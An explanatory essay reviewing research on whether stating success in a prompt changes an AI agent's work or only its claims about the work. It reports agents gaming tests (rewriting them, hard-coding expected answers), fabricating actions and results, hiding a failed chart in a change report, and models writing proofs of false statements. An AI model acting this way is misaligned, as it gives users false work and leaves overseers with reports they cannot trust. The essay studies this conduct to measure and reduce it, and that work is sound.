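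The researchers chose the prompt by collecting worked solutions that had reached the right answer and looking for the prompt that made those solutions most probable. The search had no penalty for making wrong solutions probable too, so a prompt that encouraged long, orderly working of any quality could have scored well. Only the later accuracy tests show that the chosen prompt improved the answers.

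The same paper shows how a search for prompts can go wrong when its measure of success is too narrow. On a test of truthfulness, some of the prompts the search found scored very high by getting the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but tells the user nothing.

### Positive thinking and a captain's log

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested encouragement more directly. They made 60 messages, one of them empty, by combining openings such as "You are highly intelligent", a plain description of the task, and endings such as "This will be fun!" Three models answered 100 GSM8K problems with each message, once giving only the answer and once working step by step.

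| Model | Answer only, no message | Answer only, average of 60 | Step by step, no message | Step by step, average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 10.5% | 35% | 40.3% |
| Llama2-13B | 7% | 7.1% | 47% | 45.4% |
| Llama2-70B | 18% | 16.3% | 63% | 66.2% |

Working step by step added between 26 and 50 points. The messages added a few points for two of the models when the models showed their working. When the models gave only the answer, the messages made almost no difference, though they slightly lowered the largest model's score. This suggests that encouragement helps only when the model writes out reasoning that the encouragement can affect.

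It isn't clear that praise caused those few points. Working step by step, Llama2-70B got 63 problems right with no message, 66 when told it was an expert mathematician, 67 when told only to solve the problem, and 69 when told both.

Battle and Gollapudi also had each model write and test its own prompts. The best-known result came from Llama2-70B, which wrote a *Star Trek*-style request for a course through turbulence. The answer then had to begin with a captain's log that included the words "We have successfully plotted a course through the turbulence". This outcome statement is about a voyage and has nothing to do with arithmetic. People have often repeated the story that it makes models better at mathematics.

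The captain's log prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions that the search used to choose it, but 52% on 50 new ones. With no message, the same model scored 60% on the new questions. The difference is only four questions, so the prompt may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. A search that tries many prompts on a few questions will usually find one that does well by luck.

Another machine-written prompt, given to Llama2-13B, contained a claim to have cleverly solved 2x + 3 = 7, but it gave the solution as 4 in one place and 1 in another. The correct answer is 2. The model solved five problems out of ten with this prompt and four with no message. One extra problem is too small a difference to support any conclusion about accuracy. But a search for high scores kept the prompt, which suggests that the truth of a success claim may have little effect on whether such a search keeps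 it.

### Proofs of false statements

A prompt can also presuppose success without stating it. "Show that the difference between the two areas is 40" implies that someone already knows the answer, whereas "Find the difference" doesn't. If the difference isn't 40, no valid proof exists, so any proof the model offers only looks like success. False statements are therefore a particularly clear test of news management.

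*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests whether models offer proofs of false statements, using 501 problems based on 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model altered each problem to ask for a proof of something false but plausible, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%.

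Models were more likely to "prove" a false statement when they couldn't solve the original problem. On the problems that asked for a proof from the start, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original and 47.2% when it couldn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 32.2% and 54.8%. A model that can't do the mathematics is less likely to notice the mistake, but it can still write something in the form of a proof.

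Petrov and colleagues attribute the false proofs to *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to go along with what a user seems to believe. To support this, they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the true opposite of each false statement, and it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. This shows that the instruction largely determines which side the model tries to prove, but not that the model could tell which statement was true. A model that couldn't tell but always followed instructions would try to prove the opposite every time.

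Asking models to validate the statement before attempting a proof was more useful. This roughly halved DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs, a drop of 34.4 points, and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 55.5% to 43.7%. A system that repeatedly checked its own work lowered Qwen3-4B's rate to 43.1%, and one that also warned the model about going along with false statements lowered it to 32.1%.

Asking the models how confident they were hardly helped. The researchers collected 16 answers to each problem from two Qwen models and tried rules that kept the answer with the highest or lowest stated confidence. The best rule, which kept the least confident answer, reduced false proofs by 6.4 points.

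The strongest current models do much better on a related test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which gives models false claims from research mathematics to prove. Since August 2026, it has used claims that mathematicians had proposed and a new paper has just refuted, including disproved conjectures. On the August problems, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, sometimes did.

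Two differences between the tests make it hard to say how much of this progress is due to the models. BrokenArXiv's prompts use the words "Try to prove", which, unlike "Show that", allow for failure. BrokenArXiv also lets models run calculations to look for counterexamples. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol also presented all its wrong answers on a companion test as guesses, so its honesty about failure doesn't seem to depend on one wording. Evidently, a prompt that presupposes success need not produce signs of success in a model that reliably separates what it has shown from what the user asked for.

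### Telling a model whether a problem can be solved

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied the opposite kind of statement. Some of its prompts hinted, more or less strongly, that a problem might have no solution. Seven open models received 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves.

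The hints made models much more likely to identify unsolvable problems as unsolvable, but only slightly more likely to give up on solvable ones. The hints therefore did more than make the models cautious, whereas the medical personas in triage may have done only that.

Xiros and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. One reads whether a problem really is solvable (the "knowledge" signal), and the other reads whether the model would treat it as solvable (the "verbalization" signal). When Gemma 4 31B was given the stronger hint, only the verbalization signal changed on 55.2% of the unsolvable problems, only the knowledge signal changed on 8.4%, and both changed on 6.7%. The researchers conclude that a hint mainly changes what a model writes about a problem, not its internal representation of whether the problem is solvable.

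The division is less clear in some models. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, with the same hint, the knowledge signal changed on about a quarter of the problems, sometimes along with the other signal. The knowledge classifier is the less accurate of the two, so some of these changes may be noise. Even when a classifier can detect the truth from a model's activity, the model may not have been using that information.

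Even so, the change in the write-up is an improvement here, because the correct response to an unsolvable problem is to say so. The hint seems to have helped the models report something they had already partly detected. A prompt stating that the problem *is* solvable could instead suppress an honest report. Xiros and colleagues didn't test that, but the false proofs in BrokenMath are what we would expect if that were true.

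If a problem does have a solution, the same statement might help by making the model persist. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 10% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. A model that gives up after two attempts succeeds 19% of the time. If believing that a proof exists leads it to make ten attempts, it succeeds 65% of the time. But suppose the claim it is trying to prove is false, and each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a flawed proof that the model accepts. Making ten attempts instead of two then raises the chance of accepting a flawed proof from about 10% to 40%.

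A true statement also supplies information. Someone who learns that a conjecture has been proved can stop looking for counterexamples and spend all their time on the proof. When a problem is open, the user doesn't have that information, so telling the model that the problem has been solved would be a bluff.

No published experiment appears to have compared telling a model that an open problem has a solution with prompting it honestly. Two recent studies are relevant to parts of the idea. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. By those forecasts, it should have solved at least 43 of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, but it solved nine. Solving nine open problems is a considerable achievement, but the forecasts were far too high,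 so the model would be poorly placed to recognize when a user falsely claims that a problem has a solution.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) had a model attempt randomly chosen conjectures in repeated passes. Longer responses in one pass didn't predict success in the next, and responses to conjectures that stayed unresolved were typically at least as long as responses to those the model later resolved. This counts against using length as a sign of progress. Extra effort may still help, because harder problems probably lead to longer responses, which would hide any benefit.

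To test this properly, researchers could use conjectures that new papers have just settled and that the model hasn't seen. They would tell the model that a proof exists for a random half of the conjectures, including some false ones, and count the valid and invalid proofs it produces. They would then repeat the test with a fixed amount of computation for every problem. If the benefit disappeared, the statement would have worked by making the model work longer, and users could get the same result honestly by asking for more attempts.

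### When the work changes

Writing "This patch passed every test" before a patch exists could improve the patch if developers had trained the model to associate that sentence with patches that really passed. It could also help if it led the agent to do more, such as trying a second repair, though an instruction would do that more reliably. Otherwise, the sentence is likely to affect mainly how the agent describes the patch. BrokenMath suggests that the risk is greatest on tasks the agent can't do, where a confident description is also most misleading.

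## What changes when the model acts and sees results

A coding agent can run its code and read the results, which a model answering an exam question usually can't do. If the prompt describes the work as successful, test results may soon show otherwise.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, and the owner asks an agent to fix the bug. The prompt also includes the statement "This run succeeded. The final patch passed all 40 tests." The agent plans a fix, edits the code, runs the tests and writes a report.

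### One run from plan to report

The announcement can affect the plan because the model reads it before planning. It might lead to a thorough repair if thorough programmers wrote most of the successful records the model learned from, or to a tiny one because tiny patches seldom break anything. It might also make the agent do less, since an agent told that the job is finished has little reason to open another file. But in *why do models task game*, a study on the Alignment Forum, some agents kept improving their code after the researchers told them that the proposed change was closed and needed no more work.

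The announcement could help most when the model edits the code. The test results depend only on the code, so the announcement can make a legitimate pass more likely only by changing the code, either in the first attempt or in a later one.

At the test step, the agent still chooses whether to run the tests and which ones to run. Once it has started them, the announcement can no longer affect the result. If x is the patch and s is the announcement, then for the computer running the tests

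P(pass | x and s) = P(pass | x)

while a model that takes s literally predicts a pass with certainty, whatever x is. Suppose the log shows 38 passes and two failures.

Whether a failed test contradicts the prompt depends on the wording. If the first patch fails a test, "The first patch passed all 40 tests" is false, but "The final patch passed all 40 tests" could still come true, since many successful runs include a failed test. A model that treats the second sentence as true should predict that a repair comes next, which could help it keep trying.

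But an agent can also get from two failures to an announcement of success without repairing the code. Suppose that in 100 old records, two tests fail midway and the last line is "all tests passed". In 70 of them the programmer fixed the code, in 15 the programmer reran tests that fail at random, in 10 the programmer weakened the tests, and in 5 the last line was untrue. A model that conditions on the last line will produce these four outcomes in roughly the same proportions, so about 15% of its runs will end with weakened tests or a false report of success.

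The report is the easiest step for the announcement to distort, because nothing comes after it to correct the agent and writing "all 40 tests passed" takes no skill. If software attached the actual test log to every report, the owner could see the two failures whatever the agent wrote.

An agent that meets a bad result can revise the work, explain the result away or report success regardless. *why do models task game* describes a run in which DeepSeek v4 Pro did all three. The prompt demanded success but did not say the agent would achieve it. It asked the agent to make a chart draw in under 150 milliseconds and to undo its changes if it failed, adding that the target "should be doable". The agent twice reversed changes that altered the chart's appearance, and later threw out all its work and started again. It then found a version that drew in 143 milliseconds, but the output matched the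 original only 7.7% of the time. It reasoned that the instructions didn't explicitly require matching output and that the change "might be considered a feature, not a bug". It marked the work as ready and did not mention the damage to the chart in its description of the change.

This happened in only 2 of 77 runs, so it is possible but not typical. However, the researchers found that this model regularly concluded it might have succeeded, based on rough calculations that happened to favour success. An agent that already does this needs less prompting from a user to believe that it has succeeded.

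### When a failure message doesn't help

Feedback can correct a success prompt only if the agent responds sensibly to the feedback. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether small models do this. At points where an agent was about to make a faulty tool call, it measured how likely the model was to write that call before trying it and again after seeing it fail. All six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to write the faulty call after seeing it fail. In a choice among four candidate calls, the faulty call's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

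To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement in one version and a message that the same call had succeeded in another. About 83% of the effect came from having the call's exact wording in the text, which the models tended to copy. Marking the call as a failure instead of acknowledging it neutrally made little difference. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

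Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then continued from the same text that had produced the mistake. In the shop example, a program that deleted the two failures would leave the agent with the announcement of success and no evidence against it. Coding agents in everyday use run on far larger models, so they may read error messages much better than these models did.

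A record full of failures also predicts further failure much more strongly than it causes it. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of simulated household tasks when its record was free of errors, but 6.7% when it scored at least 0.4 on the paper's measure of accumulated errors. Hard tasks lead to both errors and failure, so the researchers inserted failed turns into the record without changing the task. This lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral turns of the same length. The worst natural runs may have contained more failures than the researchers inserted, but task difficulty probably explains most of the 33-point gap.

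A statement of success in the prompt could have a similar effect in reverse. Even if successful runs look very different from unsuccessful ones, adding a line from a successful run to the prompt may raise the chance of success only slightly.

### Agents trained with the outcome in the text

Researchers have also trained agents on text labelled with outcomes. In *Long-Context Language Decision Transformers and Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*, Gontier, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) did this with five text adventure games. They used *decision transformers*, which are models trained to produce an action that matches a stated reward.

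Each game came with one complete walkthrough. To get worse runs as well, the researchers followed the walkthrough part of the way and then took 100 random steps, which gave them 1,005 records per game. They trained a language model on these records, with a score from 0 to 100 written before each action.

The score did change what the agent did. When the model simply chose the score it thought most likely, it played worse than when the researchers gave it the best possible one. But it could match that performance by choosing its own target g after each new observation o, using the rule

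g = argmax P(g | o) × exp(αg)

where a larger α favours higher scores. If scores ran from 0 to 1 and α were 10, for instance, the model would aim for 1 instead of 0.5 unless it thought 1 was more than 148 times less likely. The target is therefore optimistic but still depends on what has just happened. "This run succeeded" at the top of a prompt stays the same however badly the run goes.

Agents that conditioned on the final score earned 36.6% of the maximum on average, compared with 26.7% for agents that conditioned on the reward still to come. Almost all of that difference comes from one game, *Enchanter*, where the averages were 231 and 45 points out of 400. The agents were also playing the games they had trained on, and a high score in the training records meant mainly that the walkthrough had been followed for longer. Conditioning on a high score therefore led the agents to imitate a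 more capable player whose moves were already in the training data.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, marked success and failure with words instead of numbers. They had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems with a calculator, checked each answer, and trained smaller Llama 2 models on the runs. Before each successful run they put a request to answer the question correctly, and before each failed run a request to answer it incorrectly. When they used the trained agent, they always asked for a correct answer. The prompt is phrased as a request, but in training it also accurately described the outcome of the run that followed.

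The smaller model averaged 55.9% on four tests when trained on 2,000 successful runs alone. Adding 10,000 failed runs without labels raised this to 63.4%, and adding the labels raised it to 64.6%, so most of the gain came from the extra examples. The labels added between 1.2 and 2.5 points across the four combinations of model size and data.

The researchers then changed the words:

| Label on successful runs | Label on failed runs | Average score |
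|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 63.6% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 63.3% |
| Good | Bad | 63.9% |
| A | B | 63.2% |
| A random string | Another random string | 64.0% |

An agent trained to associate "incorrect" with successful runs did about as well when asked for an incorrect answer as the ordinary version did when asked for a correct one. The label's effect came almost entirely from training rather than from the word's dictionary meaning.

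Other attempts have had modest or no success. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports early experiments in which training on a mixture of successful and failed chat sessions worked less well than training on successes only, and labelling each session as a success or failure made little difference. The researchers suspected that the model blends the two kinds because it doesn't settle at the start of a session on whether it will go well. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *NAT*, repeated the labelling method on Llama 2 with slightly different training. The average was 51.0% with successful runs only, 54.9% with unlabelled failures added and 55.9% with labels.

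More recent work has moved away from a plain label of success or failure. *AgentHER* (2026) starts with a failed run and writes a new goal that the run did achieve. If an agent was asked for the cheapest flight but found only the fastest, the run becomes an example of finding the fastest flight. The method keeps the new goal only if the record supports every factual claim in it and two language models both judge the run a success.

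A failed run can also contain good habits, such as looking at a file before changing it. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model completed 16.1% of test tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. The same model completed 15.4% after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and 20.6% after training on the same number of successful runs by DeepSeek. Successful runs helped, but labeling runs only as successes or failures would have missed the large difference between Claude's and DeepSeek's runs as training data. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, completed only 3.5% of the tasks after training on the failed runs.

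### False success without a success prompt

Agents can falsely report success even when nobody has told them they succeeded. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter post about a 2025 model, reports that the research group Transluce found o3 making up actions it claimed to have taken while working on a task. Users appear to have asked for results without telling o3 that it had already achieved them. The post speculates that o3 learned to fake some tool calls because training had rewarded it for successful ones.

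Another explanation, closer to the simulator account, is that o3 was filling in the details of a person doing the job. One user complained that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents. The claim was unlikely to fool anyone, but a human researcher might well have written it. Both explanations could be right for different claims, and faking a test result has a more obvious benefit than inventing a weekend of reading.

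*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested eleven agents on tasks with broken tools, missing inputs or files that couldn't be downloaded. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Some created the missing file. The tasks put pressure on agents to succeed by requiring a result that wasn't fully available, but the agents weren't told that they had succeeded.

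In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of that pressure by altering the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the description, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one set drawn from real software projects. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it required.

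On a set of smaller problems with contradictory tests, they compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests:

- "Implement the function" as described "and pass all tests".
- The same, without the words about passing all tests.
- A request to look for faulty tests and explain them, with a reminder that correct code matters more than passing.
- A request to stop and explain if a test is faulty, and not to shape the code to get past it.

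With either of the first two prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. With the fourth, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The four prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems.

Dropping the explicit demand for success helped little, probably because a visible test already shows the agent what counts as passing. Telling the agent what to do when the test and the description disagreed helped much more. None of the four prompts stated that the code had passed, so the experiment didn't test the effect of announcing success.

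When agents received feedback and could submit again after a failure, the average pass rate on the original software tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the contradictory versions rose from 33% to 38%. In the shop example, the two failed tests might therefore lead the agent to a better repair or to a way to bypass the tests. When agents could hand an impossible task to a human, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

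Newer models still cheat on problems of this kind. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on a 2026 system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model), reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems without a special prompt and on 20.0% with one that discouraged cheating. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. The prompt was an instruction about conduct, and neither condition included a statement of success.

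Honest reporting has improved more sharply. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the record of a coding session that contains failures and asks it to summarize the work, without stating or demanding success. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that 4.6% of summaries were dishonest, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test only requires the model to describe work already in the record, so a good score doesn't mean that an agent will find out whether its own work succeeded. The same system card also describes Mythos 5 skipping checks that would have taken very little effort and presenting guesses as facts in Anthropic's daily use.

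Cheating and overconfidence may be related. *why do models task game* compared many models and found that those that cheated more on coding tasks also more often made up an answer about a nonexistent command-line tool. The researchers considered this weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, since a developer's priorities could affect both behaviors.

### What training on checked results rewards

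Most current agents were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. This training links the model's confident actions to its own results.

Suppose programmers skip the full set of tests only when they are sure of a repair, and 95% of those repairs work. When they are less sure, they run the tests, and 80% of those repairs work. In their records, skipping the tests is the better sign of success, so conditioning on success makes a model skip them more often. But the agent lacks the information that made the programmers sure. Its repairs work 55% of the time when it skips the tests and 75% of the time when it runs them and fixes what fails. Reinforcement learning uses the agent's own results, so it teaches the agent to run the tests. In the padlock experiment, training a model on its own attempts likewise removed most of its false predictions of success.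 Russo's theorem on imitating success also assumes that the record comes from the agent's own actions.

A check on the patch doesn't make the report honest, however. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the average push towards writing a at a given point is proportional to

P(a) × (Q(a) − V)

where Q(a) is the expected reward after writing a, and V is the average expected reward over everything the model might write there. By the time the agent writes its report, the patch is finished. If the reward depends only on the patch, "all tests passed" and "two tests failed" have the same Q, so the average push is zero. Training can make the agent a far better programmer without giving it any direct reason to report its failures.

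Training a model to copy only successful runs may create a different problem. Every report of success in those runs is accurate, but the model gets no practice reporting that something went wrong.

Now suppose a language model judges the work by reading the report. When a patch has failed, the judge accepts 40% of confident reports and 5% of candid ones. A confident report then raises the expected reward by 0.35, so training will favour it. Writing "all tests passed" was only a sign of success before. It still doesn't improve the patch, but it now helps the agent get the reward, so an agent that chose purely by causal effects on its reward would write it.

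Tests can be just as easy to satisfy for the wrong reasons. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) describes SpecBench, a set of 30 large programming tasks with some tests the agent can see and others it can't. Every leading model did almost perfectly on the visible tests but failed hidden ones that imitated real use. Many of the failures were subtle bugs, but one program was a 2,900-line table of memorized test answers. A reward based on the visible tests would have given that program full marks.

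One remedy is to train the agent to report accurately on its work, as well as to do the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken an instruction or taken a shortcut. When two tests have failed, a reward for accurate reporting gives "two tests failed" a higher Q than "all tests passed", which a check on the patch alone can't do. But whoever scores the report needs reliable evidence of what happened, or the agent could learn to write convincing confessions instead of accurate ones.

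### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have told randomly chosen current agents that their run succeeded and then measured both their work and their reports of it. Gumaan's success messages come closest, but they concerned single tool calls in small models. In their analysis, Zhong and colleagues truthfully told Claude Opus 4 that each record it was sorting was a successful cheat, so that it would be less likely to mistake the cheating for honest work. This suggests they expected a statement about the outcome to change how a model interprets evidence, which is the main worry about using a false one.

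A direct test could give the same agents the same programming tasks, choosing one of these openings at random for each run:

- no statement about the result;
- a neutral sentence of the same length;
- "This run succeeded. The final patch passed every test.";
- "The final patch must pass every test.";
- "Run the tests, and report any that still fail."

The tasks should include some that no legitimate patch can pass, and the researchers should score every patch with hidden tests. They should also check each claim in the agent's report against the record of its run. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* offers usable definitions for this, such as "unsurfaced error", a failure that appears in a tool's output but not in the agent's summary, which claims success. The announcement would have helped cause success if it raised the hidden-test score, but would have added only signs of success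 if it left that score unchanged and produced more false claims.

The effect could be small, so a test would need many runs. With a success rate near 50%, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 4,400 independent runs per opening, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Using the same tasks for every opening would reduce the number somewhat.

Even a large test of whole runs wouldn't show which step the announcement affected, because agents with different openings would write different patches and see different logs. The researchers could instead stop some runs at the first failed test, copy them, and add or remove the announcement before letting each copy continue. The copies would have the same code and log, so any difference in what the agents did next would come from how the announcement changed their response to the failure.
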